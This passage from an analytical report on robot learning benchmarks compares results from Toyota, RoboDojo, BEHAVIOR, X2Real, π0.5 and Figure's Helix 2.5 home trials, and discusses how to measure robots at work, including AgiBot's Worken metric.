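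Averaged over tasks, the model with further training beat the single-task policies in every setting, real and simulated. On individual tasks, the difference was often too small to detect. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the model had a significantly higher success rate.

| Tasks | Conditions | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data | usual | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
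| In the pretraining data | changed | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
| New, short | usual | – | 2 of 3 |
| New, short | changed | – | 3 of 3 |
| New, long | usual | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| New, long | changed | – | 1 of 5 |

On the simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the model with further training had an advantage more often when conditions changed. It did worse in two comparisons, one under usual conditions and one under changed conditions. In the comparison under usual conditions, it turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of attempts, and in 89 of the 200 attempts the robot never left its starting pose.

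On the long simulated tasks, the pretrained model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a single-task policy trained on all of them. When the task was setting a breakfast table with a real robot, the pretrained model needed only 15% of the demonstrations to beat the single-task policy, which never completed the task.

Without further training on the test task, the pretrained model had no consistent advantage over single-task policies, and on real robots it was significantly worse in three of eight comparisons. The study is therefore good evidence that broad training makes specialists easier to produce, but not that it produced a capable generalist. The team attributes the result partly to the model's small language component, which made it unreliable at following instructions. A coding error that mis-scaled some of the pretraining data may also have contributed. The team found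 the error after the trials, and repeating them would have cost too much.

The Toyota team warns that many of the effects it measured were detectable only with more attempts than is usual in the field, and sees a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The team's own intervals describe particular trained policies, so they omit the noise from training itself, where a second run on the same data would produce a somewhat different policy.

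The absolute success rates mean little outside the study, because the team made its tasks hard. It aimed for policies to succeed about half the time, so that differences between them would be easy to see.

### RoboDojo and its human baseline

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares policies from different developers on the same robots, whereas Toyota compared versions of its own model. Its July 2026 results cover ten policies on 18 physical tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots (the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X). The tasks range from stacking bowls to plugging in a charger and taking Lego apart. Developers and testers had 100 demonstrations of each task for training, and every policy attempted each task ten times, for a total of 180 attempts per policy. Three evaluators scored each attempt under a double-blind protocol. A separate simulated test has 42 tasks and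 covers 30 policies, including these ten.

| Policy | Real success rate | Real progress score | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12.8% | 22.9 | 6.9% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 7.2% | 12.0 | 1.1% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 4.4% | 9.0 | 3.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 3.9% | 7.9 | 4.2% |
| X-VLA | 3.3% | 7.6 | 6.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.7% | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| π0 | 1.7% | 5.8 | 1.5% |
| StarVLA-α | 1.7% | 4.1 | 3.2% |
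| Spirit v1.5 | 0.6% | 1.6 | 0.1% |
| DM0 | 0.0% | 0.0 | under 0.1% |
| Expert teleoperators | 100% | 100 | 76.0% |

The best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 23 of its 180 attempts, and 11 of those successes came from just two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. If the 180 attempts are treated as one sample, the confidence interval for π0.5's success rate is about 9% to 18%, and the interval for second-place InternVLA-A1 is about 4% to 12%. These intervals overlap, so even the order of the top two is uncertain. The totals seem repeatable, however. When Chen and colleagues ran three of the policies through the whole test three times, the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points.

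A full round with π0.5 took 3.4 hours, or a little over a minute per attempt. At that pace, 300 attempts at one task would take about five and a half hours, and 3,000 would take more than two days without a break.

The expert teleoperators completed every real task on every robot by moving a matching pair of arms, which the robot's arms copied. The motors and grippers are therefore good enough for all 18 tasks, so π0.5's 87-point shortfall must come from how the policy perceives the scene and controls the arms.

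A teleoperator's failure is less informative, because the person may be struggling with the controls. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, experts using virtual-reality equipment succeeded only 76% of the time, and 64% on tasks that required precision. Some of that shortfall probably comes from the interface, the time limits or the simulated contact between objects. Even if an operator gets a perfect score while watching the table directly, the robot's cameras could still be limiting the policy's performance.

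The operators were also far from typical users. Everyone who operated the real robots had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training demonstrations.

In RoboDojo's simulated tasks, many policies failed to hand over or line up a key but carried on with the insertion movement. The top policy in simulation, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had an overall success rate of 8.8%. On the tasks that test generalization, its progress score dropped by 93% when the objects, clutter and lighting varied. For instructions with goals absent from the training tasks, no policy exceeded 1.7%, while the experts reached 80%.

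*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra now ranks above all 40 public policies in the simulated comparison, although it is still weak at precise and fast movements.

### When simulated and real scores disagree

The two rankings in the table above differ in places. InternVLA-A1 is second on real robots but eighth of ten in simulation, while X-VLA drops from second in simulation to fifth in reality. Chen and colleagues caution that the simulated and real tasks do not match one to one. InternVLA-A1 also got 11 of its 13 real successes on bowl and bottle tasks with the Piper, a robot that the simulated test doesn't use. Its higher rank on real robots may therefore reflect the choice of tasks more than the difference between simulation and reality.

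Other differences are physical. On a real robot, camera images are noisy, commands arrive late, and small position errors build up until the gripper misses. Unstable control also has worse consequences. In simulation, DM0's erratic movements would only have lowered its score, but on real robots they required close monitoring or a safety intervention.

Robots sometimes succeed more often in the real world than in simulation. Toyota's team also ran its three short real-world tasks in simulation, where it expected more success, but on two of the three, all the policies did better on the real robot. On the mug task, the likely reason was that simulated attempts ended at a fixed time, while the human tester let the real robot continue. When the team counted only real successes within the same time limit, the real robot's success rate was similarly low. The team has not explained the result on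 the other task, placing a kiwi in the center of a table.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge has the fastest recent progress. A simulated two-armed robot on wheels does tasks ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Entrants receive 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each task. The challenge ranks them by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) gives that year's winner a success rate of 12.4% on hidden starting arrangements. In November 2026 the winning team, The North Star, reached 48.2%.

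The 2026 edition had 100 tasks instead of 50, so these figures are not directly comparable. On the original 50 tasks, He and colleagues succeeded in 38.1% of attempts at the public starting arrangements, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner. They did so despite a shorter time limit, which was 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration instead of 2.

Most of that gain required new methods. The 2025 winners, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, kept their design and mainly trained it for longer (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). Their Q-score on the original tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. A system by He and colleagues, built on a model that predicts future video as well as movements, reached 0.588 on the same tasks. Larchenko and colleagues finished ninth, even though GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot in 14 of the 100 tasks.

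Policies scored 48% on BEHAVIOR, which runs in simulation, and 12.8% on RoboDojo's real robots. Simulation alone cannot explain this gap, because the best simulated score on RoboDojo was lower than the best real one. Tuning probably explains part of it. RoboDojo's testers put many existing models through a common procedure, whereas BEHAVIOR's entrants spent months on one contest. One team, He and colleagues, trained separate add-ons for 17 groups of tasks and for four skills, and wrote rules for keeping the gripper open at particular stages of particular tasks.

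Unlike a real kitchen, BEHAVIOR's simulator also pauses while the policy computes. The BEHAVIOR Challenge allows one second of running time per simulated step, and the robot takes 30 steps per simulated second. The longest task, with about 22 minutes of simulated activity, has a limit of nearly 11 hours.

A policy trained on simulated images also may not work on real ones. The organizers advised entrants against a faster rendering method because its visual artifacts might be unlike anything in a policy's training data. A real kitchen differs from the simulated one far more than the two renderings differ from each other.

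Public test arrangements can also inflate scores, because teams can keep adjusting their systems to them. In 2025, The North Star's success rate was 12.8% on the public arrangements and 7.6% on the hidden ones. In 2026, the Shanghai group reported 45.4% on the public arrangements, but the contest entry that used its method scored 32.0% on the hidden ones, though the two may have been different versions. He et al. saw no such drop, scoring 40.9% on the public arrangements and 41.2% on the hidden ones.

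### Why there is no ImageNet for robots

Computer vision had a common benchmark in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labeled pictures. Most researchers tested their programs on a subset with 1,000 categories, such as "Golden Retriever" and "Sofa". Anyone could test a program on the same pictures and labels, so results from different laboratories and years could be compared directly.

Robot success rates from different tests are rarely comparable. π0.5 succeeded in 12.8% of RoboDojo's real-robot attempts in July 2026. In November, the Shanghai group reported 26.7% for the same model on 12 tabletop tasks of its own. The tasks, robots and further training differed, so plotting the two scores on one graph would wrongly suggest that the model's ability had doubled in four months. The Shanghai group's own action model succeeded in 57.9% of attempts at those tabletop tasks, 40.6% of BEHAVIOR's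 simulated chores, and 94.0% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test with shorter tasks.

Laboratories also choose which tests to report. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out that there are now so many simulated benchmarks, each suited to different methods, that a developer can easily pick the ones on which its model does best.

Changes in equipment and test conditions also make it hard to compare results over long periods. An image dataset from 2009 can be reused unchanged, but robots wear out and laboratories replace them. The Toyota team changed its grippers and wrist cameras while it was still collecting training data. Even BEHAVIOR, which comes closest to a shared benchmark, changed its tasks, time limit and simulator software between its first two editions. To measure a trend reliably, a laboratory has to rerun the old policy alongside the new one, on the same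 robot and the same tasks.

That is possible for policies that anyone can download, but companies such as Tesla and Figure develop the robot and its software together. For complete robots, *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* suggests something closer to a sporting event, with competitors racing to load a dishwasher in a test kitchen. According to the paper, the major companies probably wouldn't take part because they have more to lose than to gain.

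## Tests with new objects, homes and tasks

A controlled trial can show that a robot folds towels well on one table, but testing whether it can fold them in general requires other tables, other houses and towels it has never handled. Researchers call a test in-distribution if its conditions fall within the range of the training data, and out-of-distribution if they don't. The gap between a robot's scores on the two kinds of test is the most direct evidence of whether an ability is narrow or general. Epoch AI considers transfer to new conditions the main bottleneck for robots that handle objects.

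### Four kinds of novelty

Testers set some objects aside before training and use them only in the test. Some differ only slightly from the training objects, such as a thicker towel that requires a small change of grip. Others are of a kind that appears in no demonstration. If no demonstration included a garlic press, a robot told to put one away must first work out which object it is.

A new place has different furniture, lighting and floors, and often less room for the robot to stand. To test a robot in new surroundings, testers take it to a building where nobody has recorded training data, or they change the background and table in a simulator.

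New tasks are harder to define, because most chores reuse movements from other chores. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a test in which the robot demonstrations covered only putting eggs into cartons, while videos of people showed how to sort eggs by color into different cartons. The researchers then tested the robot on sorting, which used familiar movements for a goal that the robot demonstrations hadn't covered. A stricter test would require a movement that no demonstration contained, such as cracking an egg.

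A new robot body differs in its joints, gripper or camera positions. Developers can prepare a model for these differences by collecting demonstrations without a robot. For *RDT2*, a model meant to control different robots without further training, people recorded over 10,000 hours of household tasks with a hand-held device. Physical Intelligence says its π0.7 model can fold laundry on a robot that never folds laundry in the model's training data.

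Most tests change some combination of the objects, the home and the task. A robot in an unfamiliar home usually encounters unfamiliar objects too, so if it fails, the test can't show whether the home or the objects caused the failure.

### How a new test stops being new

The simplest leak occurs when engineers record training demonstrations in the room where they will later test the robot, which was normal practice until recently. Near-duplicates are harder to catch. For example, a "new" towel may be the same product as one in the training data.

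Engineers can also leak data by adjusting a policy to a test home, much as BEHAVIOR's entrants could adjust theirs to the public arrangements. A home therefore stops being new once the developers base decisions on what happened there.

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese robotics company X Square Robot, points out that a policy can memorize a simulated scene because the scene can be reproduced exactly. Developers can also get the same arrangement of objects every time by fixing the random seed, the number that determines how the simulator arranges them. Many older benchmarks make memorization easier because they offer a handful of pick-and-place tasks with a fixed set of objects.

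A tester can check for memorization by changing something that should not matter. A policy that has learned to put a cup on a plate should still succeed when the tablecloth changes or the plate moves. If it has only learned to move its gripper to the plate's usual spot, it will fail when the plate moves. Several simulated benchmarks, including Colosseum and REALM, make controlled changes of this kind.

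### X2Real and the green booth

X2Real, which X Square Robot released in September 2026, is a simulated benchmark with 44 tasks. All its demonstrations come from one simulated booth with green walls, and there are 300 demonstrations for each tabletop task. The company trained four policies on these demonstrations, then tested each in the booth and again under varied conditions. For basic handling tasks, the background, lighting, table surface, objects, positions, gripper, cameras and table height change. For tasks that test dexterity, only the background, lighting and table surface change.

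| Policy | Success in the booth | Success when varied | Progress in the booth | Progress when varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall-oss-preview | 53.90% | 34.26% | 67.25 | 56.63 |
| π0.5 | 26.12% | 16.13% | 46.19 | 37.75 |
| DreamZero | 4.85% | 3.45% | 34.21 | 32.12 |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | 4.08% | 3.20% | 17.85 | 14.10 |

The best policy, wall-oss-preview, is X Square Robot's own unreleased model. It and π0.5 succeeded almost 40% less often when conditions changed. Booth scores alone would therefore have greatly overstated how well either model would do elsewhere.

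DreamZero's progress score (34.21) and success rate (4.85%) differ because the policy regularly completes some stages of a task but almost never the last one. Both figures come from the same attempts in the booth, so novelty doesn't explain the difference. In a task that requires hitting something a set number of times, DreamZero earned 78.8 progress points and never succeeded. X Square Robot finds the same pattern in the other policies, especially in tasks that end with a precise movement, such as plugging in a charger.

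The progress scores also make DreamZero look more robust than its success rates do. Its overall progress score fell by only two points when conditions changed. On the seven basic handling tasks, progress barely changed, from 47.0 to 46.4, but the success rate nearly halved, from 15.4% to 7.9%. A small drop in progress is therefore poor evidence of transfer when the policy rarely completes a task.

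Averages hide large differences between tasks. Wall-oss-preview put fruit in a basket in 97.5% of attempts in the booth and 87.5% under varied conditions, which is good transfer. It put a cup on a plate in 90% of attempts in the booth but in none under varied conditions, and its success rate at opening a door fell from 90% to 2.5%. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which implies 40 attempts per task, so chance cannot explain the drops on the cup and door tasks.

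The stacking task is more revealing, because the blocks and the robot stayed the same and only the surroundings changed. The success rate of wall-oss-preview fell from 70% to 10%. A wheeled robot that carries objects between two places did even worse. X Square Robot changed the backgrounds and the look of the tables, kept the objects, layouts and tasks the same, and allowed 120 seconds instead of 90. Average success fell from 58.3% to 5%, or six successes in 120 attempts. When the task was to move fruit to a basket, the robot still picked up the fruit in 31 of 40 attempts, compared with 39 in the booth, but it put the fruit in the basket only three times, compared with 36.

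The loss is probably larger than the overall drop from 53.9% to 34.3%. X2Real's total weights categories equally, and one category contains a single task, picking objects off a turntable, which therefore makes up an eighth of the total. Wall-oss-preview never succeeded at this task in the booth but succeeded 32.5% of the time under varied conditions, a result the company does not explain. Without that task, the policy's overall success would fall from about 60% to 34%.

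All of this happened in simulation. To check that the simulator resembles reality, X Square Robot ran an older policy on eight tasks in a real booth and in a simulated copy. Across the tasks, real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.84 for progress scores and 0.74 for success rates. The match was close for easy tasks but poor for precise ones. For example, the real robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of attempts, while the simulated one never did. The company made this comparison only in the booth, so it is still unclear whether a real robot would lose as much performance when the wallpaper changes.

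### π0.5 and the value of other people's homes

A policy trained in one booth may fail elsewhere, so Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 in many places. The model later came first in RoboDojo's real-robot trials, with a success rate of 12.8%. The company had tested the earlier π0 in places that closely matched the training data. For *π0.5* (2025), it tested wheeled robots with arms in homes absent from the training data, asking them to put away dishes, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor.

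Only about 400 hours of the training data came from wheeled robots like the ones in the test. The rest came from stationary robots in many other homes, the various robots used to train the original π0, people coaching a robot aloud, and web data such as captioned pictures. To find out what each source contributed, the company trained versions of the model without it and gave them two tests. One was ordinary cleaning, and the other was putting particular objects into a drawer, including kinds that were not in the robot demonstrations. The "following" columns show how often the robot acted on its instruction, for instance by choosing the right object.

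| Training data | Cleaning: following | Cleaning: success | Unfamiliar objects: following | Unfamiliar objects: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without the original π0 robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

"Success" here is an average over parts of a task, such as the share of objects put in the right place, so it is closer to a progress score than to RoboDojo's success rates. The full model did better on the test with unfamiliar objects than at ordinary cleaning, presumably because moving one object into a drawer is easier than cleaning a room.

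Removing web data from training made almost no difference to ordinary cleaning but lowered success with unfamiliar objects by 20 points. A model can learn what an oven mitt looks like from a captioned picture, even though the picture contains no motor commands, and the robot can already pick up soft objects.

Removing the stationary robots did the most damage, and it did so in a particular way. If success requires following the instruction, that version of the model succeeded in 31 of every 33 cases in which it went for the right object. It could still move things, but it mostly moved the wrong ones. The version without the original π0 robots followed instructions more often but succeeded in only 49 of every 67 such cases, so it lost some skill at handling objects as well. (Removing any source also makes the training set smaller, and part of each loss may come from that.)

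Recordings from the stationary robots helped wheeled robots work in new homes. This is useful to developers because a fixed arm on a table is much cheaper to install in a stranger's kitchen than a mobile robot.

Physical Intelligence also varied the number of places in the training data. Performance in new homes rose steadily with that number, and after about 100 places it approached the performance of a version trained in the test homes themselves. Most of the remaining failures must therefore have had causes other than the homes being unfamiliar.

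π0.5 nevertheless lost 38% of its successes on X2Real when conditions changed. X Square Robot had given it further training in a single booth, and its earlier experience of many homes did not protect it. It seems that a developer who adapts a general model to a new chore also needs demonstrations of that chore from many places, or the model will become narrow again.

### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, Figure, an American maker of humanoids, published the largest test so far of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. Its founder, Brett Adcock (2026), called generalizing to unseen places "the holy grail for robotics". Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed.

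The model first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behavior. Engineers then used demonstrations from other locations to train three policies from that model, one for each chore. Figure calls the test "zero-shot". *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), stresses that the term applies to the homes and the objects but not to the chores, which were not new to the robot.

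박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning engineers, reproduces Figure's counts. The control policies had the same design and were trained on the same demonstrations of the chores, but not on Index.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
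| Towels | all four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet spread | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the total without Index, but its own counts come to 8.3%.

The robot got no partial credit, and a trial ended in failure if a person had to step in for safety. It had one minute for each toy, three for each towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Before each trial, people scattered the toys and dropped the towels without arranging them. Figure says it recorded no data in the 30 homes and did not use results from them to choose between versions of a policy. It also had an AI model, and then a person, check that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the demonstrations of the chores.

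Figure ran the trials itself. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes the evaluation as blind. Blind testing would stop an evaluator from favoring the policy with Index, but Figure still picked the homes and the chores. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 极客公园, compares the homes to 30 well-lit show apartments. Adcock also posted four hours of video, far more than the usual clip. That is still only 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the video must be a selection unless Figure sped it up a great deal.

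The low score for tidying does not mean that toys are harder than towels. If each of 14 toys is an independent step, as in the earlier 20-step example, the success rate per toy is the 14th root of the rate for the whole chore:

0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.81

So training on Index would have raised the success rate per toy from about 81% to 94%, which multiplied the success rate for the whole chore by eight. For towels, the same calculation gives a rise from about 54% to 89%. Real failures are not independent, since a robot that can't reach behind one sofa will miss every toy there. But the per-item figures are still a better guide to how much the policy improved, while the whole-chore figures better show how useful it is.

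### What the human data contributed

The difference between 8% and 56% is much too large to be chance, even allowing for attempts in the same home sharing a bed and a sofa, so Index did help. How much it helped depends on the alternative, and Figure chose a weak one. The control policies started from random numbers and learned everything, including how to recognize a towel, from demonstrations of one chore. The comparison therefore shows only that pretraining on recordings of human behavior is better than no pretraining. To test whether it is better than ordinary pretraining, Figure could have used controls that started from a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text, as its previous model, Helix 02, did.

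Figure also says that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index, but a small share of such a large dataset can still be many hours of data. The company says Index gains about 35 minutes of human experience every second. That is around 50,000 hours a day, and 1.90% of it would be more than 900 hours. By comparison, Toyota's team trained its entire model on fewer than 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Having this much data doesn't make the test unfair, because people also fold many towels before they do it in someone else's home. But the result is weak evidence of how well the model would do chores that are rare in Index.

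Figure also reports what it calls a scaling law. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and kept everything else the same. The error in predicting the robot's next movements fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. The company used the smaller models' results to predict the largest model's error to within 0.54% of the total change.

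A smaller prediction error doesn't necessarily mean a higher success rate, and Figure has published success rates only with and without Index. *EgoScale* (2026), which trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person human video, also found that prediction error fell predictably as data increased, and that the error correlated strongly with how well a real robot performed. This makes it more likely that additional human data would raise Helix's success rate, but it doesn't show how much data it would take to get from 56% to 95%.

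### Failing in a new home and failing anywhere

Two people in the industry criticized the Helix results as soon as they appeared, according to 极客公园. Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires generalization and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failures. This is a fair point about the product, because a robot that leaves toys on the floor more often than not isn't useful in a home. Zhao is also a competitor. Sunday Robotics reports that its own system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, but each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket.

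Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and argued that the numbers prove Figure's method, imitation learning, does not generalize. By his definition, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place.

Ensslen's definition doesn't separate a robot's reliability from how well its skills transfer to new places. A robot that succeeds in 56% of attempts in both familiar and unfamiliar homes is unreliable, but it transfers perfectly. If it succeeded in 99% of attempts in familiar homes and still 56% elsewhere, it would be more useful in familiar homes and no worse elsewhere, but it would transfer badly. Distinguishing these cases requires the same policy's score in a familiar home, which the Helix trials do not include. The nearest substitute is Figure's comparison with Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it worked.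 According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 achieved a success rate comparable to Helix 02's across the 30 homes with half as much demonstration data. If so, most of its failures probably come from ordinary unreliability, and it would fail nearly as often in a familiar home.

This agrees with the π0.5 experiment, in which training on data from 100 homes nearly removed the disadvantage of working in a new one. X2Real's results appear to conflict with these findings because its policies learned each task in one booth. The three studies suggest that the penalty for a new place depends mainly on how many places the training data cover. Developers know how to reduce that penalty, and doing so takes money and time more than new ideas.

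### New tasks are another matter

The evidence is much thinner for new tasks. The table below lists what changed between training and testing in each study.

| Test | Objects | Place | Task | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2Real, wheeled robot | same | new appearance | same | same |
| X2Real, basic handling | varied | new appearance | same | gripper and cameras varied |
| π0.5, cleaning | new | new | same | same |
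| Helix 2.5 | new | new | same | same |
| Egg sorting | same | – | new goal, known movements | same |

Only the egg test changes the task, and it changes the goal without requiring a new movement. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that robots could learn from human videos in this way only once their own training data were diverse enough. This is encouraging because it suggests that one kind of variety in training data can enable another kind of transfer.

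Other results are discouraging. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, no policy exceeded 1.7% when the goal was absent from the training tasks. In X2Real, a small change in wording can amount to a new task. Wall-oss-preview succeeded in 87.5% of booth attempts at a set of instruction-following tasks. Under varied conditions, it succeeded in 75% of attempts with deliberately confusing instructions, but only 2.5% on a task the benchmark calls "negative expression", which presumably tells the robot what *not* to pick. This task required no new movements. The policy had apparently learned to respond to object names and ignore the word that reversed the meaning. General-purpose language models rarely make this mistake, and when X Square Robot let GPT-6 Astra control the arms, negative expression was among the tasks where it improved most over wall-oss-preview.

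Developers mostly handle new tasks by collecting demonstrations. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an average success rate of 75% on four difficult tasks with under ten hours of data for each, compared with 40% for π0.5. The model also raised the best success rate on RoboCasa365, a simulated household benchmark, from 46.6% to 57.6%. These results show progress in how quickly a model can learn a chore, but a model that needs several hours of demonstrations for each chore can do only those for which someone has collected them.

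### What would count as broad physical ability

An optimist can point to a clear improvement since 2024, when developers still tested the leading models in rooms much like the ones used in training. In April 2025, π0.5 worked in unseen homes, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. By September 2026, a humanoid was completing more than half of its chores in 30 unseen homes, without partial credit. A skeptic can reply that both companies had their robots make beds and pick things up off the floor, and that there are hundreds of other household jobs.

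Both are right, because they concern different kinds of novelty. Transfer to new places and to new objects of a familiar kind has improved measurably. Breadth of ability depends mostly on transfer to new tasks, and there is little evidence of that yet. The Helix result is strong evidence that Figure's robots can do these three chores in homes like the ones the company rented, but weak evidence that they could do a fourth. A company that chooses three chores and collects demonstrations of each could get to 56% even if its model were no good at cleaning a bathtub.

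A better test would use a random sample of ordinary jobs, since more attempts at the same three chores would not help. Outsiders would draw up a long list, from descaling a kettle to changing a duvet cover, and pick from it at random after the developer had finished training the robot. The robot would work in homes the developer had never visited, using whatever the residents owned. It would get the same instructions as a new cleaner, perhaps with one demonstration. A person new to the home would try the same jobs so that impossible ones could be discounted. One attempt at each of 300 jobs would be enough to estimate the robot's success rate on the whole list to within about six percentage points.

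A robot that completed most of those jobs without help would have broad physical ability in the home, even if it were slow. If the same model could then do so with a different pair of arms, that would show that the ability came from the software rather than from one well-tuned machine. Even a 20% success rate would be remarkable, and more informative than 99% on towels. In the meantime, developers could publish a figure that is much easier to produce: the hours of demonstrations that each of their two latest chores required. If that number fell steadily towards zero from one chore to the next, it would be the best early sign that robots were learning to do housework in general.

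## Records from robots in daily use

During a trial, someone tidies up after each attempt, but a robot at work starts each attempt with whatever the last one left behind. If it pulls two napkins off a stack instead of one, the extra napkin is in its way when it reaches for the next. Such errors can pile up until the robot is stuck in a position it has not learned to escape. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that robot foundation models often get stuck this way in long runs, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that many of them fail a few hours into a shift and need a person to find the fault. Both articles draw on Dyna Robotics, an American company that sells folding robots and has an interest in stressing the problem.

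A record of daily work can include the hours between interventions, the output per hour over a whole shift, the time lost to breakdowns and charging, the staff needed, and whether the customer keeps the robot. Interventions are best counted per item as well as per hour. A robot that handles 10 items an hour and needs help every ten hours has one intervention per 100 items. A robot that handles 300 items an hour and needs help every hour has one intervention per 300 items, so it is more reliable per item even though it needs help ten times as often.

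Robots that work long shifts may still need human operators. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts at campuses and offices for over six months, but Rivière and Denain note that the company has said publicly that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

Robots in use can also spend most of their time idle. The restaurant chain Kura Sushi has 116 active KettyBots, which carry drinks to tables. According to *Kura Sushi Integrates KettyBot to Elevate Service and Scale Smarter*, a page by the vendor RobotLAB, the robots work a little over 4,000 hours a month in total. That is about 34 hours each, or just over an hour a day. Assuming that each active robot works eight hours a day would overestimate the total sevenfold.

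### AgiBot's Worken

AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, proposed a measure of robot work in October 2026 and called it Worken, a blend of "work" and "token". AgiBot (2026) describes it as "a proposed framework". The formula, as 胡 (2026) reports in *给机器人算“绩效”*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, is:

Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × output relative to a person

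Active robots are those on duty, not stored in a warehouse. Hours count only if the robot works without depending on people. The last factor is the number of people it would take to match the value of the robot's labor, so one Worken equals one hour of one person's work.

Suppose that 100 robots each work alone for 8 hours and produce half as much as people would:

100 × 8 × 0.5 = 400

That is what 50 people would do in the same shift. Fifty robots working as fast as people would also score 400, and so would 400 robots working at an eighth of human speed. A customer may not care which of these fleets does the work, but someone judging the robots' ability needs to see the three factors separately. For factory humanoids, the last factor is probably well below 1. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) cites the Financial Times for an estimate that UBTECH's Walker S2 reaches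 30–50% of human productivity on selected tasks.

AgiBot has calculated Worken for a tablet factory in Nanchang, security guidance on the Guangzhou metro, and entertainment at the Chimelong theme park in Zhuhai. The largest total, 33,480, came from 300 robots at the theme park. That is 111.6 per robot, but over what period? AgiBot's total comes without one. It can't be a single day, because each robot would have had to do the work of more than four people around the clock. If the period was a week, each robot did about 16 hours of human work a day. The robots started at the park around late September and AgiBot presented the total on October 29, so it may cover about five weeks, in which case each robot did a little over three hours of human work a day. (33,480 is also exactly 300 × 31 × 3.6, which would fit a 31-day period, though this could be a coincidence.)

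The meaning of "output relative to a person" is even less clear. In a tablet factory, someone can count the tablets. At Chimelong, humanoids and robot dogs perform, give tours, sell things and keep visitors company at more than 100 spots, and no human employee does a robot dog's job. AgiBot could compare the number of shows, the wages saved or the visitors attracted, and each would give a different ratio.

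Comparing robots' rental prices with human wages would overstate what the robots can do, because renters also pay for the attention robots attract. An AgiBot press release lists "attention value" as a benefit of humanoids at tourist sites, and Koetsier, in *You Can Now Rent This Robot For $1,000 Per Day*, calls the company's rental price "more marketing budget than payroll strategy". A person paid $20 an hour earns $160 in an eight-hour day, so a robot rented at $1,000 would count as more than six people. Once visitors got used to robots, the price and the ratio would fall, even if the robots performed as before.

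### The people who look after the robots

AgiBot began its large deployments with one staff member for every robot and later reached one for every three. It aims for one for every ten by the end of 2026. Staff charge the robots, deal with damage and update the shows. They also have to plan for surprises, such as children hugging the robots.

The Worken formula does not subtract these people's hours, but the table subtracts them for the invented fleet of 100 robots, assuming the staff work the same eight hours.

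| Robots per staff member | Worken | Staff hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 800 | −400 |
| 3 | 400 | 267 | 133 |
| 10 | 400 | 80 | 320 |

With one minder per robot, the fleet uses twice as much labor as it replaces, and its Worken is still 400. A fleet saves labor only if each robot's output relative to a person is higher than the number of staff per robot. AgiBot's co-founder Peng Zhihui told reporters that customers will never buy at scale if every robot comes with a "nanny".

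This correction makes the theme-park figure much less impressive. If each robot was on duty eight hours a day for 31 days, it did 111.6 hours' worth of human work in 248 hours. With one person for every three robots, each robot also took up about 83 hours of staff time, which leaves a saving of about 29 hours per robot.

Andrew O'Shei, who teaches app development in Paris, welcomes the shift of attention from shipments to work but doubts that the inputs are reliable. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* that the time a robot is switched on often includes frequent interventions, resets and pauses to cool down. The human baseline also depends on how narrowly the task is defined. People can handle a bin that is turned the wrong way, but a comparison that includes only correctly placed bins doesn't measure that ability.

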